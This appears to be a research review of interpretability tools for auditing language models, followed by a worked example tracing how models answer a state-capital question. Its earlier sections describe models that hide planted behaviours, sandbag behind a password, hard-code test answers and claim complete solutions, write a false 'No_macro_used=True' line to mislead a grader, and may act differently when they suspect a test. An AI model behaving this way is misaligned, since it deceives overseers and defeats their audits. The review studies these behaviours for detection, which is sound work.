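With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the activations of the model under investigation. In this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the investigated model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also relied on a helper to write prompts. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

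For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 generic prompts through the model and collected the strongest features on each token. They used a language model to keep only the positions where the features had a common theme. Generic prompts may never activate a feature for behaviour that appears only in a particular situation, so the test could underestimate what an auditor would find with more carefully chosen prompts.

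SAEs made the clearest difference for a model that criticises AI regulation when users mention specific laws. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until the bias showed. If SAEs made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 1.5% of the time, and Sheshadri and colleagues had 56 models to choose an example from, so the way the agent used the features is better evidence that SAEs helped than the numbers alone. Other tools did better on this model. The agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and 15 times with each of two tools that write prompts.

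Features were less useful with a model that secretly cheats on impossible programming problems. It writes code that returns the expected answers to the test cases, then presents this as a complete solution. The SAE showed relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test whether the model cheated.

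The two cases differ in how closely the features matched the hidden behaviour. "AI regulation" nearly names it, and an agent that asks about that topic will soon see the bias. "Programming problem format" describes only the setting where the model cheats. An agent still has to think of cheating, and then give the model a problem that it can't solve honestly. Feature labels usually describe topics, so they may be more useful for finding biased opinions than for finding a pattern of actions.

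Evidence that looks useful on its own often doesn't improve an audit, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Tools can even distract the auditing agents. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often made false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agents' success rate fell to 22.3%.

The training method also had a large effect on how much the tools helped. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use the model's internals averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the same tools scored three or four points lower than chat alone.

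### Features and hidden ability

A model is sandbagging when it hides how capable it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt included a password. A blue team had to identify those two. It classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could also train the models.

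The blue team did not use SAEs, so Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards on the two sandbagging models. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such features tended to be less common in the original Llama 3.3 70B, where more of the top features were about the task, such as step-by-step mathematics. An auditor could reasonably have found this difference suspicious.

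But the ordinary model would have looked suspicious too, because its most active feature on the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although it hadn't explicitly refused anything. Another feature, for admitting that information might be wrong, was more active in one sandbagging model during tests, but its activity only weakly matched how much the model was holding back. This feature was also not among the most active, and seeing the difference required comparisons that the blue team could not make during the game.

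The researchers knew which models were sandbagging when they looked at the features, and this knowledge makes it easier to see meaning in words such as "error" and "refusal". Even so, they remained "largely divided" over whether SAEs would have helped. A blind comparison with ordinary models would be more informative, because an auditor needs to know how often models that are not sandbagging have equally suspicious features.

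### Predicting whether an edit matters

Researchers had planted the behaviour in all these language models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for surprising behaviour that nobody had intended models to learn. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of outputs for a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. The input names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone.

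The researchers collected thousands of such cases, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. An AI agent flagged an unexpected response, proposed causes, and tested them by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. Each experiment was turned into a claim that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers counted the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had chosen to test each one.

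A second AI model, the predictor, then read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also call a tool up to five times. Each call could return NLA explanations, or the labels of the 15 most active SAE features, at up to 32 token positions. The predictor could not edit the prompt or change activations, because doing so would have given it the answer or something close to it.

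The score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. If a predictor gives two true claims 0.9 and 0.4, and two false claims 0.6 and 0.2, the true claim has the higher estimate in three of the four pairs of a true and a false claim, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

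The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| With NLA explanations | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any predictor. The differences were tiny for Opus and GPT-5.5, but Gemini did much worse with SAE features and worse still with NLA explanations. Gemini ranked a true claim above a false one 79% of the time when it had only the conversation, and 65% when it also had the NLA explanations. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and token positions for Opus and found no setting with a clear gain. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either.

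The NLA explanations changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. AUROC hardly changed because it depends only on the order of the estimates, and lowering them all by a similar amount preserves that order.

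The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 sampled true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but nearly all of it was already in the conversation. Adding the hints to a prediction based on the conversation raised AUROC by 0.001.

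### A plausible story about a streamer

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a live-streaming site, but did not name a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only once, as the default setting for a different tool. When the researchers changed the default to "testchannel_abc123", Gemma stopped choosing xqc, so it had been copying the default.

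When it had only the conversation, the predictor noticed where the name came from and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would matter. It then read the NLA explanations, many of which described giving examples of famous streamers, such as Ninja. This made sense because xQc is a famous streamer. The predictor decided that Gemma had chosen a celebrity from memory and wrongly lowered its estimate to 0.32.

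The explanations may have been partly true. Gemma could well represent "xqc" as the name of a famous streamer, even though it chose the name for another reason. Checking the explanations against the activation would not have exposed the predictor's mistake, because the mistake was about what caused the choice. The readable account made a simpler explanation, visible in the prompt, seem less likely.

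In another case, the NLA helped. A user asked for a small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and can't write replies. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer users in natural language. From the conversation alone, the predictor estimated a 0.5 chance that this would change the recommendation. The NLA explanations never mentioned the difference between models that can write text and models that can't, so the predictor concluded that the reminder would not help and lowered its estimate to 0.25. With the reminder added, Gemma still recommended the wrong kind of model.

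The predictor was also relying on what the explanations left out, which can be misleading. In one case, Gemma was given the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" and wrote a story about the actor's secret donations to charity. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" stopped this. The NLA explanation for "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor moved its estimate towards "no effect", from 0.34 to 0.20, and was wrong. Something's absence from an explanation is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. The predictor treated it as strong evidence, which would account for many of its shifts towards "no effect".

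Karvonen and colleagues took these examples from earlier runs, and the predictor's estimates can vary between runs. The overall scores are better evidence of how useful the tools are.

### What NLAs found in Claude

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

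Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted language names in the NLA's explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the NLA was naming languages at random.

The model seemed to focus heavily on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer a user's "real" language from small clues. The researchers searched the training data and found matching examples. This is good evidence for the explanation, though retraining without the faulty examples would have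 tested it more directly.

It is less clear whether the auditors needed the NLA. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses about the cause. Opus 4.1 included the faulty data among its first three hypotheses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so six times out of ten. In the other three NLA case studies they checked, the cause was also among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. An auditor with several hypotheses also has to decide which to investigate first, and the NLA's repeated early references to Russian would help with that.

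In another Opus 4.6 case, researchers asked the model for a sum and rigged its calculator to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive anyone. The NLA had given the researchers a hypothesis quickly, and they tested it with a slower method, an attribution graph, which showed the model drawing on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

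Some findings are harder to check. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and its code included the line "No_macro_used=True". NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. The code itself showed that the line was false, so the NLA added only the motive, which an auditor can't confirm by reading the code. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer had mentioned.

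### Does the model think it is being tested?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair, and researchers check whether Claude blackmails him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

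The model's beliefs can't be observed directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the NLA explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they used a language model to judge the explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses. If even one explanation referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness.

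| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests and real coding sessions | More than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% of real sessions |
| Steering activations towards or away from the idea of a test | Awareness moved in the expected direction on all six tests |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Awareness was the same or lower on all 11 tests, though some differences could be chance |

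On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never wrote that it might be in a test, so the NLA detected something that reading the model's answers would miss.

The 4% baseline comes from two sessions out of 50, both about designing tests. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test with slightly more than 5% aware transcripts is not clearly different from ordinary use. The rule also amplifies rare errors. If the NLA wrongly mentions a test in one explanation per thousand, about 5% of transcripts will have at least one such mistake in the explanations of their 50 tokens.

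Another possibility is that the explanations describe the text instead of the model's beliefs. Some of them named the benchmark or said that the task matched its format, and a model can recognise the style of an exam question without concluding that someone is testing it. The comparison with real sessions and the rewritten prompts don't rule this out, because both changed the text. The steering experiment is less open to this objection, but it shows only that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when researchers add it to the activations, not how often the idea is there otherwise.

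The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote that it might be in a test, partly because few of the 50 tokens fell near the sentence where the model wrote this. Even explanations for neighbouring tokens did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything. The evidence supports such comparisons reasonably well, since measured awareness moved in the expected direction or stayed the same in all the steering and rewriting experiments.

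### Planted and natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had already helped auditors find planted behaviour. They think the tools failed on natural behaviour because it lacks the unusual traces that narrow training leaves. In models trained to hint at a secret word, for example, an auditor can find the word by looking for concepts that are active but absent from the text. In the xqc case, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so there was nothing unusual to find.

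This could also explain why NLAs did better in the audits of Claude. Nobody planted the language switching, but the reference to Russian appeared before anything in the prompt suggested it. Many of the model's answers also didn't mention the idea of a test. If so, the usefulness of NLAs may depend on whether the activations contain something an auditor can't get from the conversation, rather than on whether someone planted the behaviour.

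The auditors also had different jobs. In the auditing games, they needed a lead they could follow up by questioning the model, and a tool that was usually wrong could still supply one. The predictor had to decide whether a specific cause was real, with no chance to experiment. Karvonen and colleagues argue that confirming a cause is usually harder than finding a lead, because a capable AI model can guess roughly the right cause of most odd behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agents often failed to generate the right hypothesis even when they had relevant features. Both findings could be right, because Sheshadri and colleagues used a smaller model as the auditor, and it was looking for an unknown behaviour rather than explaining one already noticed.

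Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, a possibility Bazzani and Mossing also raised to explain their results on hints. If so, better descriptions of activations won't solve the problem, and auditors will need circuits or experiments to identify causes. Karvonen and colleagues also consider it possible that the information is there but current tools can't extract it.

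Their test can't settle this, because it covers only behaviours whose cause someone can find by editing the prompt, and in those cases an auditor would run the edit. NLAs are most valuable when that isn't possible, as with a suspicion that the model never mentions. A fairer test would use natural behaviours with causes that researchers have confirmed but an auditor can't find in the conversation, such as other errors in the training data.

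## Choosing a unit for a given question, with a worked example

In several of the audits, a tool gave accurate information that didn't help with the auditor's question. Starting from the question makes this less likely. A sensible order of work is:

1. State the claim that the explanation has to support, and a result that would count against it.
2. Decide whether the explanation is for finding leads, predicting behaviour, repairing the model or giving assurance about it.
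3. Choose the measure and the baselines before looking inside the model. At least one baseline should use no access to the internals.
4. Start with the coarsest unit that could answer the question.
5. Test the explanation by intervening on the model, using inputs that played no part in finding it.
6. Move to a finer unit where the test fails.
7. Report what the explanation leaves out.

### Settling the claim, the measure and the baseline

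Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't accept an explanation as mechanistic unless it makes testable predictions. They cite two research groups whose explanations of the same model both looked valid but contradicted each other. Readers can choose between such explanations only if the two predict different results, so it helps to write down the competing explanation along with the claim.

The measure used to judge an explanation should match what the explanation claims to explain. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models ethical dilemmas with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit a model's activations halfway through to imitate adding or removing the suggestion. In a DeepSeek model, a module trained to match the activations recovered only 20.4% of the suggestion's effect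 on the output probabilities, while one trained to match the probabilities recovered 47.8%, despite being worse at rebuilding the activations. Judging the modules by reconstruction would therefore have favored the one that was worse for explaining the model's answers.

The same study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Running the questions with and without the suggestion is enough to show that it lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%. Reading the responses is a much weaker baseline, because Im and colleagues found that only 113 out of 500 openly acknowledged the suggestion. By looking inside the models, they also found that much of the suggestion's influence seemed to pass through the wording of the question and through punctuation and line breaks, which they tested by patching the original models' own activations there. In the audits of Llama 3.3 70B, too,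 the best tool only generated prompts, so a method that reads activations should have to beat a good set of prompts.

### How coarse is too coarse

A unit is too coarse if the competing explanations predict the same result for every experiment on it. For example, suppose a model answers a question about Dallas either by working out the state first or by recalling which capital goes with each city. Replacing a whole layer's activations with those from the same question about Oakland gives "Sacramento" in both cases. Replacing only a feature for Texas is more informative, because this should change the answer only if the model uses the state.

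Only some failed tests are a reason to try a finer unit. If ablating a component damages many unrelated tasks, the component probably does several jobs, and finer units may separate them. If replacing the whole component has no effect, the claim may be wrong, unless backup parts are compensating for the change. If the coarse unit passes, the researcher can stop, since finer units add more parts to interpret and more choices to justify.

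### The Dallas question from outside

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with 98% probability. The obvious explanation in words is that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If this is right, the model should also answer "Austin" for Houston and "Sacramento" for Oakland.

Alternatively, the model may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both accounts predict the same answers for well-known cities. Asking the model separately which state contains Dallas and what the capital of Texas is would not distinguish them, because a model could answer both questions correctly without using either fact here. Telling it to suppose that Dallas is in California would show whether it can take two steps when prompted, but not whether it normally does.

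The claim to test is therefore that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step towards its answer, and that changing this step changes the answer. This claim leaves open whether the model can also reach "Austin" by another route. The explanation will be used for prediction, so the test is whether the model outputs the capital of another state when a researcher replaces its representation of Texas with one of that state.

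### Six groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer with an attribution graph, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They sorted the important features by hand into six groups: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

In the graph, the Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, the state features activate the Texas features. The capital features activate the "say a capital" features, which make the model name a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" features, skipping Texas. If the graph is right, both accounts of the model's behaviour are partly true.

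The researchers fixed the labels and groups before they ran any interventions. They then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to minus twice their usual activation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the capital features, it answered "Texas" (66%). Suppressing the "Texas" or "say a capital" features cut "Austin" to 6% or less, while suppressing the state features left it at 91%.

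The graph therefore lets us make predictions that we can't make from the account in words. If the model no longer represents the place, it should output the wrong capital. If it no longer represents the request for a capital, it should output something other than a capital.

To test the Texas step more directly, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on features from a matching question about another place:

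| Replacement for Texas | Strength of the new features | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

All five published swaps worked, which is good evidence for the claim because merely damaging the model would rarely produce the right capital. But five is too few to estimate a success rate. A method that worked on 60% of questions would succeed all five times about 8% of the time, even if nobody had selected the examples. The places that aren't US states also needed a stronger push, which may mean that their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

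The swaps alone would not have revealed the shortcut, because pushing the Texas features far below zero can overwhelm the shortcut's effect. To find out how much of the answer depends on Texas, a researcher could set the Texas features to zero, leave the Dallas features alone, and see how much of the original 98% remains.

The six-group diagram has the usual gaps for error terms and attention. It also omits a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely and may keep the model from being overconfident. The group names are approximate. One "Texas" feature, for example, responds to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters here but could matter a lot for a legal question.

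### The same step on a hundred questions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the middle step in Gemma 2 2B on a larger set of 100 questions. The middle step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. GPT-5 mini read descriptions of the features in each graph and sorted the features into groups, at a cost of about five cents per question. The graph for Dallas had 42 features.

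GPT-5 mini produced a group for the right state or country on 97 of the 100 questions. For two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini did not group, and for the third it contained none. GPT-5 mini was given the question and Gemma's top three predictions, so it may have inferred from them which group should exist. The 97% therefore measures how often a reader who knows what to look for can find the middle step. A control with the question hidden would be useful.

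The interventions are better evidence. Patel and colleagues used the same two settings on every question instead of adjusting the strength case by case. Setting the middle-step features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. The same happened on questions Gemma got wrong, so finding a Texas group in a graph doesn't mean the model will answer "Austin".

### Twenty-three neurons in Llama

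Six groups of features are enough for the claim about Haiku. Someone who wants to edit a model, or to avoid a transcoder's errors, has a reason to use neurons instead. Arora and colleagues used neurons for 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

On the Dallas question, they kept the neurons whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens, which left 257 neurons. They had also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task they tried. They then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels, which fell into the same six groups as Haiku's features.

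At this level, a reader can see how loose the group names are. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The groups describe what the neurons do on this question, so it would be a mistake to use the "Dallas" group as a detector for Dallas.

Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state", which had also made little difference in Haiku. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Because the researchers chose a multiplier for each group, the result shows that five groups can change the answer, but not that the model needs them at their usual strength.

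They also multiplied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, by values between 0 and 2 across all 50 questions. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. An engineer could use this specific prediction, but it concerns the last step and doesn't test the Texas step.

### When the groups are set to zero

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues automatically sorted the neurons from the same Llama model into 64 groups, then set one group at a time to zero. Of the 25 groups they tested on the Dallas question, only the group for naming capitals changed the model's top answer, from "Austin" (96.5% probability) to "Texas" (93.4%).

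Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" was still the top answer at 52.7%, ahead of "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. On a similar question about California, zeroing the "Los Angeles California" group left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. Anyone relying on the verbal explanation would have expected both answers to disappear.

The rest of the answer might come from a shortcut, from neurons that the algorithm put in other groups, or from attention heads, which these circuits don't explain. To narrow this down, a researcher could zero several groups at once. Until then, the evidence supports "the model uses the state" better than "the model depends on the state".

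A repair needs to be tested on questions other than the one it is meant to fix. Llama seems to get a question about Georgia wrong, since with an irrelevant group about Florida set to zero, it answered "Georgia" (62.5%) instead of "Atlanta" (33.6%). Zeroing a group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, at 43.6%. But the same change lowered "Sacramento" on the California question to 74.2%, compared with about 94% when most other groups were zeroed.

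### Comparing the levels

| Level | Parts | What a reader can predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 3 steps | Answers for other well-known cities | Shortcuts, and how the answer changes if a step fails |
| Grouped features in Haiku | 6 groups | Which kind of wrong answer follows from disrupting each group | Error terms, how attention chooses what to move, the feature against "Austin" |
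| Neurons in Llama | 23 of 257, in 6 groups | The effect of editing particular neurons | Attention, the other 234 neurons, the 12 excluded ones |

The last two rows differ in more than the unit. Haiku is a commercial model that completed a statement, while Llama is a smaller open model that answered a question in a chat. The intervention strengths also differed, so we can't tell from these results whether features or neurons explain this behaviour more faithfully. The direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" comes from Haiku's graph, and Llama may not have one.

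The agreement between the two models is encouraging, but the results aren't fully independent. Arora and colleagues set out to reproduce the Haiku study, so they knew which six groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons by hand. The automatic grouping is better evidence, since it also separated neurons for naming a capital from neurons for Dallas and Texas. A fair comparison of units would trace features and neurons in one model on the same questions, as Patel and colleagues have started to do with Gemma.

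### Matching the unit to the use

| Use | Starting unit | Check it needs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding leads | Descriptions in words, or feature labels | Follow up each lead with new prompts, and run the same tool on a normal model | Prompts alone find as much, or the normal model looks just as suspicious |
| Predicting behaviour | A rule in words, then grouped features if the rule's rivals predict the same answers | New inputs or swaps, with predictions written down first | People predict just as well without the explanation |
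| Repairing the model | A whole component or a single direction | The fix works on new inputs and leaves other tasks alone | Other answers get worse, or the error returns when the wording changes |
| Giving assurance | Tests of behaviour, with internal units as additional evidence | Change the suspected cause in the input and search for the worst cases | One clear counterexample, or a large part of the computation left unexplained |

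Current units are weakest when used to assure that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if they used their method to look for a problem and found none, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed it.

A report on any of these uses should disclose:

- the claim, the intended use, and the result that would have counted against the claim
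- the exact model and prompts, with the number of cases tried and how many gave no useful explanation
- the number of parts in the explanation, and any that the researchers removed by hand
- who or what named the parts, and whether they had already seen the question and answer
- the value or strength used in each intervention, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- the scores on new inputs, including the worst cases, beside the baseline without access to the internals
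- the error terms, attention, pruned parts and rival explanations that remain unexamined
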